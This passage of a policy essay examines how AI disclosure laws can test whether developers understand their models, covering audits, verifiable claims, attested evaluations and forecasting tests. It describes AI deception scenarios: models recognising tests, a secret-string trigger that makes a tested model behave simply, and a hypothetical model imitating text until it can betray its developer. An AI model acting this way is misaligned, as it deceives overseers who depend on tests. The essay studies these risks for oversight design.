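Some employers may have had audits and kept them private. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the audits. This is plausible because the most the city could fine an employer was thought to be $547,500 a year, for a violation every day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

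The audits that did appear were often weak. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 they could find up to early November 2024. About one audit report in six used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some of these the auditor had made up applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group, except by chance, whatever the real software does, so neither the employer nor anyone else could learn anything about the tool from such an audit.

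Missing data caused a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. As an invented example, suppose a tool selects half of all men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for a ratio of 0.9, and 50 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.6 if the tool rejected them all and about 1.27 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of unknowns and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

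Employers published some unflattering results. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues gathered were below 0.8, but 53% of audits in the later, larger collection had at least one ratio that low. This is some evidence that the law led employers to disclose unwelcome facts, at least those employers willing to post their audits.

Enforcement did little to help. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The city relied on complaints and received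 two in two years. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using. The Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing.

### Three gaps

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures of this kind into three gaps. The paper covers laws on training data, but its scheme fits other disclosures well.

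The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires firms to disclose. For example, a novelist may want to know whether a developer trained its model on a particular book. The novelist can't learn this from a statement that the training data include copyrighted works, and would need some way to ask about the book itself. SB 53's questions about how developers "approach" catastrophic risk leave a similar gap.

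The enforcement gap lies between the legal duty to disclose and whatever makes firms do so accurately. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with American nutrition labels, which advocates of similar labels for AI often cite as a model. These labels are far from boilerplate, since they give numbers in a standard format that a laboratory can check. Yet when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped verifying them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Federal law gives consumers no right to sue over such labels. Competitors can sue, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did to Coca-Cola, but they will pay for a lawsuit only where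 they have sales to win back.

The third is the impact gap, between disclosure and any change in what firms do. Readers may not understand the information or may have no better product to switch to, and firms may respond in ways the legislature did not intend. After American law required labels to declare sesame, an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient. Shen and colleagues attribute this to firms being less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than for declaring too little. Managers list every imaginable business risk for the same reason.

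### Why vagueness is the safe choice

Firms produce empty or unreliable disclosures when nothing they file could turn out to be wrong, when nobody checks it, and when being precise carries risks that being vague avoids. Not every case meets all three conditions. Company risk factors meet the first and third. The Nimrod safety case and the food labels contained many claims that turned out to be wrong, and the lack of checking was enough to let them through. In New York, the second and third conditions applied, and employers could also decide that the law did not cover them.

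A rule that removes only one of these conditions will probably fail because of another. If legislators demand precise claims about a model but pay nobody to test them, they should expect errors like the one about the Nimrod's fire suppression system. Inspectors who receive only statements such as "we take a rigorous approach to risk" will have nothing to test. Even precise claims and good inspectors may not be enough if candour harms developers, because developers can leave their worst findings out of the filing or avoid looking for them.

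That last possibility, which Wright and colleagues call deliberate ignorance, is the most troubling one for a rule meant to test understanding. Suppose two developers' models share a dangerous flaw. One developer finds it and must either publish something plaintiffs can use or mislead readers by leaving it out. The other never looks, and files a clean report in good faith. If the informed developer fails because it delays its filing or words it evasively, while the uninformed one passes, the requirement's separation is negative and a pass becomes evidence of ignorance. California's AB 2013 already creates a mild version of this incentive, since a full account of training data can help copyright owners sue.

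### Disclosures that changed what firms did

Some earlier rules have had an effect. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers shied away from automated hiring tools because of Local Law 144, even though nobody was enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. The law plainly required these employers to say whether they used the software and to publish a few ratios, and they preferred to avoid the software. Better enforcement may also help, and Shen and colleagues see signs of this in Mexico's food labelling.

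These are a handful of employers, and it is unclear whether applicants were better off, since human recruiters can be biased too and don't have to publish their ratios. But these cases suggest that a short factual disclosure can change a filer's behavior in a way that pages of description don't, if the filer expects someone to react to it. A legislature that mainly wants developers to be more cautious might reasonably settle for a few numbers of this kind. The legislature would not learn from them who understands the model, because an employer can stop using a hiring tool without knowing how it ranked anyone.

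## Which claims about a model can an outsider check?

Anyone who looked inside the aircraft could have disproved some claims in the Nimrod safety case, but no evidence could disprove the statement "We face intense competition." *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) urges AI developers to go beyond general statements of principle and make claims that outsiders can test. It calls these verifiable claims and defines them as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true.

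A claim about a model needs four things before an outsider can check it. It needs a measurable quantity, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. It needs stated conditions, including which version of the model the developer tested. It needs a threshold, so that some results would make the claim false. The outsider also needs enough access to the evidence to tell whether the claim is true.

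Brundage and colleagues recommended ten ways to make checking easier, and several are now in use. One is red teaming, in which outside experts attack models to find their weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work of this kind with Anthropic and OpenAI. Incident reporting is now a legal duty, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Among the other recommendations, secure hardware, covered below, is at the pilot stage, and interpretability is still mainly research.

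Some claims in a document can be easier for outsiders to check than others. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash reports a score that Google computed itself on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test, and a score on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles that the organisation behind the puzzles verified. For another test, Google released the full dataset, so anyone who can query the model can try to repeat the result. These scores all measure ability, and outsiders usually have less access to what they would need to check safety claims.

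### Five kinds of safety claim

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, should demand better evidence for safety claims about frontier AI. It sorts these claims into five types and lists the materials behind a result that a checker would need.

| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs | What developers usually leave out |
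|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in a benchmark | Prompts, judging method, scoring rules, model version | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
| Alignment reduction | A training method cuts toxic outputs by 80% | Training settings, the reward model that scored outputs in training, evaluation software, the original model | Reward model and evaluation software |
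| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no added help with weapons of mass destruction above a threshold | Test protocol, threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test set | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) | Jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
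| Risk-card summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and any independent access |

The first example is a measurement and the last is a verdict. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers give the least evidence for verdicts, which matter most because a verdict such as "low risk" can justify a release, while a benchmark score alone usually can't. They base this ranking on their own reading of transparency indexes, not on a count of published claims, but it is consistent with the vague safety frameworks described earlier.

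Some of these materials would be dangerous to publish, so the proposal would let authors show them in confidence to a panel of independent experts. Authors who won't show the panel their evidence may still mention the claim as context, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. A regulator could adopt this rule almost unchanged. Developers could still write "low risk" without showing evidence, but they couldn't use the claim to argue that a model is below the threshold, which removes part of the advantage of being vague.

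An invented submission in the paper's appendix shows what such a panel might find. The developer tests a model on 2,400 prompts about weapons and uses another AI model to grade the answers. The panel discovers that the grader disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200. If the sample is representative, roughly 190 of the 2,400 grades could be wrong, and the developer has not allowed for this when comparing the result with its threshold. The example also contains an unintended error. It says that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase, and readers can catch this only because it gives both numbers.

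Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each review would take the panel 40 to 60 hours in total. That seems manageable for a regulator dealing with the 5 to 15 companies that the EU code's drafters expected, though a company may make dozens of important claims about each model.

### The assumptions behind a test

Even a result that outsiders can reproduce may not support the conclusion a developer draws from it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three assumptions behind any argument that a model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous ability:

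- The testers thought of all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, more complex task.
- The testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

They add seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them. They argue that unless the developer can justify the assumptions, the test results are not evidence of the model's abilities beyond the tests.

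Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and they suggest that regulators could halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They think developers may be able to justify assumptions about misuse by people, because testers can work out what people might try. They know of no adequate way at present to justify assumptions about harm by a model acting on its own. If they are right, a strict version of the rule would effectively ban development.

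A milder version that only required disclosure would have the opposite problem, because the ten assumptions are public and an uninformed developer could copy them and add a paragraph of plausible reasons to each. A better rule would require developers to state what observation would refute each assumption. For the third assumption, a developer might write, "No outside team with permission to fine-tune the model will raise this score by more than 5 points in 200 hours of work." A developer has to have explored its own model to name such a small figure with confidence. An uninformed developer could protect itself by writing 50 points instead of 5, but the regulator would then know how little the original score meant.

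### One sentence rewritten

A system card might say, "Testing found that the model gives novices no significant uplift in biology." Uplift is the extra success people have with a model's help. "Significant" could mean important or statistically detectable. In the second sense, a developer could make the sentence true by testing very few people, because a trial with a dozen participants will hardly ever detect uplift.

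A randomised trial is one way to measure uplift properly. METR (2026) described one in which AI did not significantly raise novices' success across three core molecular biology tasks combined, though it showed signs of helping with individual steps. The table uses a similar design, with invented details, to make the sentence checkable.

| Rewritten claim | What the step adds | What it costs the developer |
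|---|---|---|
| "The model does not much raise the share of novices who complete three set laboratory tasks." | A quantity | It must run a trial with a comparison group, and can't switch to a more flattering measure afterwards |
| "With its safeguards off, version 3.2 does not much raise the share of novices who complete the three tasks in eight weeks, compared with novices who have only internet search." | Conditions | The claim covers one version, and readers can see how hard the test was |
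| "With its safeguards off, version 3.2 raises that share by less than 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence." | A threshold | It needs many more participants, and the claim may fail |
| The same, with "The regulator may inspect the protocol and every participant's records, and may repeat the trial on version 3.2." | Access | It must keep the version and the records, spend staff time on inspections and risk exposure of its mistakes |

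The final version would be false if, for example, the regulator reanalysed the records and could not rule out an uplift of 5 points.

The threshold can be the most expensive step. Suppose a share *p* of novices succeed without the model, and the model in fact makes no difference. To have an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of *d* with 95% confidence, a trial needs roughly this many people:

people in each group ≈ 6.2 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

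If a tenth of unaided novices succeed, ruling out an uplift of 15 percentage points takes about 50 people in each group, while ruling out 5 points takes about 450. A developer therefore has a good financial reason to choose a loose threshold, so the regulator should set it.

Such trials are also slow. The trial that METR described in February 2026 measured how much AI helped in mid-2025. By the time a developer finishes a trial like this on version 3.2, it may be selling version 4. Most developers will therefore rely on quicker automated tests and will have to defend the assumption that these tests are a good substitute.

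### How to commit to a result without publishing it

A developer may have good reasons to keep a result secret for a while. If it has found a jailbreak that works on a released model, publishing the details before fixing the model would help attackers. But if it publishes nothing, it can later change its account of what it knew.

A cryptographic hash solves much of this problem. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find a second file that matches it. The developer writes its result in a file, publishes only the hash, and releases the file later. Anyone can then hash the file and check whether the strings match.

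The file should also contain a long random number. If it contained only "Refusal rate: 94%", a reader could hash that line with each whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched.

Anthropic (2026) uses this method for security flaws that its models find in open-source software. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. At first an entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the status and severity after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, and names the project and the type of flaw only when the confidentiality period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the page with a note saying so.

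The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. They come from Anthropic's own records, and the company acknowledges that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A disclosure law could fix this by making developers lodge each hash with the regulator, which would record the time. It should also make them open every file by a deadline. Otherwise a developer could lodge hashes of two files, one reporting a pass and the other a failure, and open whichever suited it. Even with these rules, a hash shows only that the developer hasn't changed its statement, which could have been false from the start.

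### How to prove which test ran on which model

Secure hardware can deal with some false statements. Evaluators want to hide their prompts from developers, who might train on them, and developers want to hide their models' weights from everyone. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe systems that keep both secret. Leaving out some details, they work like this:

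1. A chip starts the testing program in an enclave, a sealed part of the computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it.
2. The chip hashes the software in the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key that only a genuine chip could hold. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature, and compare the hash with that of the program they agreed to run.
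4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted prompts.
5. The program runs the test and releases the score. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a further attestation ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the prompts.

A developer using this system could not report a safer model's score under another model's name or secretly drop prompts on which the model did badly.

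The first prototypes were slow. Schnabl and colleagues tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary processors because the enclaves they chose did not support the graphics chips that normally run AI. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics chip. They also had to compress the model, and the compressed version scored 51% on a general knowledge test, against 59% for the uncompressed one.

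Newer chips have removed most of that slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1% to 3% when the system was set up well and 30% to 40% when it was not. They did not test whether the protection holds. Evaluators can also study a model's internal activity inside an enclave without removing the weights from it. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a trial of this on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, which ran 33% to 38% slower than without the protection. Their company supplied the platform, so this is a vendor's account.

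The most realistic demonstration so far is one that Google announced in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a research institute that works on verifying AI, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller and older models. The model and the prompts were both secret. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

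Trask and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders in the pilot could not inspect all of Google's code, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system independently to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The protection depends on the cloud company and the chipmaker not colluding, and here the cloud company was also the developer under test, so a regulator would do better to run such tests on another company's cloud.

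It should also control who can touch the machines. According to SecurityWeek, academic researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker can extract the keys behind attestations by attaching a small device to a server's memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple. A developer that runs the test in its own data centre has this kind of access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes recent work that ties each attestation to a registered machine in a secured building. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the gap between demonstrations and everyday systems "substantial", so a law requiring attested tests of every large model next year would probably be premature.

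### Accurate numbers from uninformed developers

Suppose two developers each report that their model refuses 94% of the same 2,400 harmful prompts, and attestations confirm both scores. The first developer has studied the refusals and knows that they depend heavily on a few alarming words, so the model will refuse less often when users describe the same request in innocent terms. The second only ran the test and recorded the score. Both claims are precise, true and checkable by an outsider, so both developers pass, and the requirement does not distinguish the developer who understands the refusals from the one who only measured them.

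Requiring verifiable claims is still worthwhile because it would catch careless and dishonest developers. But any developer with enough money can meet the requirement by hiring people who measure well. Attestations would have confirmed the benchmark scores of the warm language models described earlier, but would not have revealed their extra errors.

Stating the conditions makes a claim's limits clear, but leaves open what happens outside them. The 94% may not hold after another round of training or in a language that nobody tested. It may not even hold in ordinary use if the model can tell when it is being tested. The second developer can measure the new rate after each change, and will again report it correctly. Its ignorance would show only if somebody asked it to predict the new rate before anyone had measured it.

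## Can a rule demand predictions that only understanding would get right?

A regulator could require developers to register predictions of a model's behaviour, with probabilities, before anyone runs the test. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's main outcome in advance, and banks check their models' forecasts against later losses. A developer can't measure what a model hasn't done yet, but it can still extrapolate from earlier models or watch a similar one, so the difficulty is finding tests where these shortcuts give wrong predictions.

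### Turner's proposal

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a very strict version in 2023, in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*. A language model writes by giving a probability to every token that could come next and then picking one. Turner would make developers forecast those probabilities:

1. The government supplies a varied set of prompts, with new ones for each attempt.
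2. The developer forecasts the model's next-token probabilities for each prompt without running the model. For "In the year 2042, humans finally", it might forecast "unlocked" at 4%, "achieved" at 1.5%, and so on.
3. The developer may use other AI systems to help only if it can predict their outputs to the same standard.
4. The government compares the forecasts with the model's real probabilities on a logarithmic scale, where forecasting 2% for a real 4% is as large an error as forecasting 20% for a real 40%.
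5. The developer passes if its average error is below a fixed tolerance.

The average could give more weight to important prompts, such as attempts to turn the model into an agent that acts on its own. Turner suggested that developers might also have to pass the test at regular points during training before continuing.

The proposal meets Hubinger's demand that a standard of understanding should not prescribe a method. It would also give developers a commercial reason to study their models and build more predictable ones. A developer that wanted quick approval for a "slightly" changed model would have to show that it could still predict the model's behavior.

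Turner first claimed that passing the test was enough to justify deploying a powerful model. On 26 June 2023, after criticism in the comments, Turner withdrew that claim and called the test one tool among several. On 26 March 2024, Turner stopped endorsing the proposal altogether, because Turner no longer believed that pre-trained models would merely pretend to be aligned. That reason is about the danger the test was meant to guard against, so it doesn't settle whether the test measures understanding, which is what matters for a disclosure rule.

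Turner expected the test to stop anyone from training new frontier models for a long time, and thought this would be good. Passing it would probably take serious effort even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million weights, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger. One commenter asked why Turner didn't simply propose a ban. Turner suggested starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it over time, but a loose tolerance is also easier to meet with shortcuts.

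### Predicting a model without understanding it

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger had already objected to prediction tests. He argued that someone who wanted to predict a language model's output would probably do best to study web text and practise guessing the next token, without looking at the model.

Simple text statistics can match much of what a model does. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a model on children's stories and compared it with rules that count which tokens followed similar short passages in the training data. The best-fitting rule's most likely next token matched the model's 79% of the time, and 68% of the time in a similar experiment on Wikipedia. These figures overstate what a forecaster could achieve, because Nguyen chose the best rule for each passage after seeing the model's output. Nguyen calls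 the result a description, and says an explanation would have to predict in advance which rule would fit.

Turner replied that a forecaster can make some progress with text statistics but must understand the model to beat a certain error rate. This is plausible, especially as the test asks for probabilities and not just the top token. But nobody knows what that error rate is, and the regulator would have to set it. Prompts unlike ordinary text would leave less room for relying on text statistics. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that on standard text, all models' predictions should correlate with the real next word and therefore with one another.

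Hubinger's other shortcut was to train a similar model and see what it does. Engineers already use such resemblances to save computing time. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), a small model guesses the next few tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. A model with 11 billion weights accepted 62% to 75% of the tokens guessed by one with 77 million in translation, and 53% to 65% in summarisation. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) used Qwen2.5's internal activity to forecast that of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 as they answered. These forecasts kept most of the accuracy of forecasts made from the target models' own activity, even though Gemma comes from a different company.

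*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) proposes training a separate model to forecast another model's behaviour directly from one sample of its reasoning, instead of forecasting through explanations. Such a forecaster may be very useful for safety, but a developer could buy one and know no more about its own model than before.

Turner's rule about helper systems is meant to block this route. One commenter found a loophole. A neural network consists of simple multiplications, each of which a person can predict, so a developer could treat every part of a forbidden helper as an approved one. Turner answered that the developer would have to predict the output of the whole combination. A developer could also train a similar model months before the test, study its outputs and bring only rules of thumb. This problem is harder to solve because a regulator could hardly forbid people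 to use what they remember.

### From testable cases to dangerous ones

Even a developer that honestly predicts the model's behavior on every test prompt may be unable to predict its behavior in the cases that matter most. A hypothetical example in the discussion below Turner's post is a superintelligent model that has its own aims and imitates web text only because this serves them. Its developer could predict it well by assuming it was a near-perfect imitator of web text. Those predictions would hold until the model had a good opportunity to act against its developer, and would then fail completely.

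A regulator may be unable to test a model under the conditions in which it would misbehave. Hubinger's shorthand for this problem is RSA-2048, a huge number published as a challenge because nobody could find its factors. A model could in principle misbehave only when it sees the right factors, and testers who don't have them can't write a prompt that includes them.

Turner thought this example unrealistic and expected developers to predict each generation of models before training a more powerful one. Turner also suspected that a model's exact probabilities reveal something about its internal workings even if the model is pretending, but was unsure how much. Turner accepted that 200 correct forecasts might not be enough, and this exchange led Turner to give up the claim of sufficiency.

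A disclosure rule can still be useful despite the objection if the regulator treats a pass as evidence only about the behavior tested. Accurate forecasts of refusals are evidence that the developer understands refusals, but little evidence about whether the model would betray the developer. Hubinger also recommends judging understanding by the worst case rather than by the average over a narrow set of inputs. Turner's tolerance applies to an average, so a developer could pass while being badly wrong on one prompt in 200, and that prompt might be the only dangerous one.

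### Models tuned for the test

Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls. In ordinary driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. This became public in 2015, after researchers had measured emissions on the road.

One of Turner's commenters cited this case and described an AI equivalent. A developer trains its model to give very simple answers unless the prompt begins with a secret string. The government doesn't know the string, so the developer only has to predict the simple answers. Turner was concerned about this trick, and the attestations described earlier wouldn't expose it, because the tested model and the released model would have identical weights. But for the product to be useful, real requests would have to contain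 the string. A regulator could therefore do what the emissions researchers did and draw its test prompts from ordinary use, including any hidden instructions the developer adds.

Other commenters suggested subtler versions, such as training the model to follow simple word-pair statistics just closely enough to pass. Turner thought this would noticeably damage the model's performance. A developer might also make its model more predictable on the kinds of prompts it expects in the test and leave it unpredictable elsewhere.

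A test can also be unrepresentative when nobody cheats. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a developer could predict its test behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about its behaviour in use.

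### Predicting the effect of edits

In a reply to the criticism, Turner sketched a variant in which the developer would predict the model's output after the examiner had changed its internals. The examiner might switch off one component, replace the internal activity for one prompt with activity recorded on another, or add a fixed pattern to the activity. For example, a developer might have to forecast that switching off a certain component will cut the refusal rate from 94% to about 35%. Statistics about what people usually write on the web would be much less useful for such predictions. A similar model would also help less, since it may have no matching component.

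The variant comes close to the part of the working definition that covers what would change the model's behaviour. It has practical problems that Turner's brief comment doesn't address. A developer can try an edit in seconds, so the ban on running the model would have to be enforced, perhaps by announcing the edits in a supervised session where staff can't use the model. A developer could also practise on thousands of edits and learn the pattern, though by then it would have learned something real about its model. And edits put the model into states that may never occur in use, so a regulator would have to choose edits that bear on a risk it cares about.

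### How to score a forecast

Turner's test compares probabilities with probabilities. More often, a regulator will see only whether a behaviour occurred, and will need a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened. A common one is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome over all prompts. The outcome counts as 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

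Suppose half the prompts in a test trigger a behaviour 90% of the time and the other half trigger it 10% of the time. An informed forecaster knows which prompts are which, and forecasts 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly. On a prompt of the first type, the expected score is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

The result for the other prompts is the same. A forecaster who knows only the average predicts 0.5 every time and always scores 0.5² = 0.25. With just 20 prompts, the informed forecaster would score worse than that about once in 400 attempts.

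Both forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they call X% likely happen X% of the time. Calibration alone therefore can't distinguish them, and theorists have proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass some calibration tests. The Brier score also rewards the informed forecaster for telling the prompts apart.

It rewards honesty as well. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, then:

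expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term comes from chance, so no forecaster can remove it. The second term is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability, so a developer can't improve its expected score by hedging or exaggerating.

The Brier score works badly for rare disasters. If a developer forecasts a 1 in 100 chance of a behaviour and the behaviour occurs, the forecast scores 0.98. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 would have scored 0.9998, which is hardly worse. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome, is 4.6 in the first case and 9.2 in the second. A regulator worried about developers dismissing serious risks should probably prefer the logarithmic score.

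### Why a score needs a baseline

A raw score means little unless we know how hard the forecast was. If a behaviour occurs 1% of the time on every prompt, someone who always forecasts 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099. Lower scores are better, and this is about a ninth of the informed forecaster's score in the example, because rare events are easy to score well on. If the law set a pass mark of 0.1, anyone could pass by forecasting rare behaviours.

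The remedy is to compare each forecast with a baseline forecaster, a cheap method that a prediction must beat to count as evidence of understanding:

skill = 1 − (developer's score ÷ baseline's score)

The informed forecaster in the example has a skill of 1 − 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 0.64, measured against the one who knows only the average. The person who always says 1% has a skill of zero.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. It could be base rates, the previous model's results, or the average behaviour of other developers' models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested the third option. It measured how often 12 model configurations from six companies showed various behaviours in different situations, then tried to predict each model's rates. The average of the other models had a mean correlation of 0.53 with a model's actual rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is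 no relation. When the model was shown the exact test questions and asked to predict its own behaviour, the correlation was only 0.24. A developer that asked its own model for forecasts would therefore do worse than someone who used the average of other models and had never examined this one.

The usefulness of the average varied enormously between behaviours:

| Behaviour | Correlation with the average of other models |
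|---|---|
| Gaming the grading of a task | 0.89 |
| Answering questions correctly | 0.83 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.73 |
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 0.67 |
| Demographic bias | 0.31 |
| Breaking policy while acting as an agent (two tests) | −0.09 and 0.38 |

If a regulator asked when a model would game its grading, someone who knew nothing about that model could pass. Asking when the model would break policy would be a better test of understanding. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation on tests of policy-breaking is specific to the model, compared with about 4% for answering questions correctly.

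They describe the average as a way to separate shared behaviour from individual behaviour, not as a bar that a model's self-predictions must beat. But a regulator wants to know whether a developer can say anything about its model that a stranger could not. The average is a fair bar for that, provided the behaviour varies enough between models for knowledge of a particular model to improve predictions.

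### Forecasting abilities

Developers have been able to forecast some results for years. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company described predicting GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It fitted a curve of the form

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants estimated from the smaller models. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

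Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also registered forecasts of how well it would solve programming problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were mostly accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On a different task, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI said it planned to register more forecasts before training large models and hoped others would do the same.

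*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) later extended this kind of forecast. It estimates the best benchmark score developers can expect to reach with a given amount of computing power, and reports a calibration error of 2.2% on data outside the range used to fit the curves. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but they show only that ability rises regularly with computing power. A developer can fit the curve without knowing why ability rises, so a rule that accepted these forecasts would do little to distinguish developers who understand their models from those who don't.

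Knowledge of an experiment seems to help more in predicting noisy training curves than smooth ones. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed forecasters the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with each run's settings, a description and some of the code. The forecasters, mostly language models and statistical methods, had to predict the rest, and their skill was measured against a baseline that repeated the last observed value. On smooth curves of training loss, the best language model had a skill of 0.66, while a curve fitter that had no information about the experiment reached 0.62. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model reached 0.43 and the curve fitter 0.13. A third of the language model's advantage on the reward curves came from reading the description and code. No method reliably identified runs that would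 later fail.

A disclosure test needs predictions that knowledge of training gets right and extrapolation gets wrong. One of Zhao and colleagues' smaller experiments is a good model for a regulator. They trained a set of runs that differed by a code change, which took effect only after the part the forecasters could see, so the early curves gave no useful clue. Two language models that read a description of the change put all 36 pairs of runs in the right order, while picking whichever run was ahead got 46% right.

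Knowledge of a model's internals can also give earlier warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied when small language models suddenly learn to continue a sequence they have seen earlier in a text. A component that looks back at the previous token forms first, and Howe used it to forecast when the ability would appear. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but typically gave only 50 training steps of warning, compared with 975 for the component. Howe fixed the component-based rule before testing it on 20 new runs in two unfamiliar set-ups, and the ability appeared within the 300-step forecast window in 19 of the runs.

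Howe also built a trap for the rule, using an artificial language in which the component was useful for another reason and preventing ten models from ever acquiring the ability. The rule raised a false alarm for all ten. A combined rule, which also required early signs of the behaviour itself, raised none. Regulators could use similar traps to find developers who have mistaken a correlation for a mechanism. However, this is one researcher's work on small models and an ability whose precursor was already known, so it is far from a test for frontier models.

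### Forecasting misbehaviour after release

The forecasts that matter most to the public are about what a model will do once people use it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that a model in use receives more requests, and more varied ones, than testers can send, so behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still appear after release.

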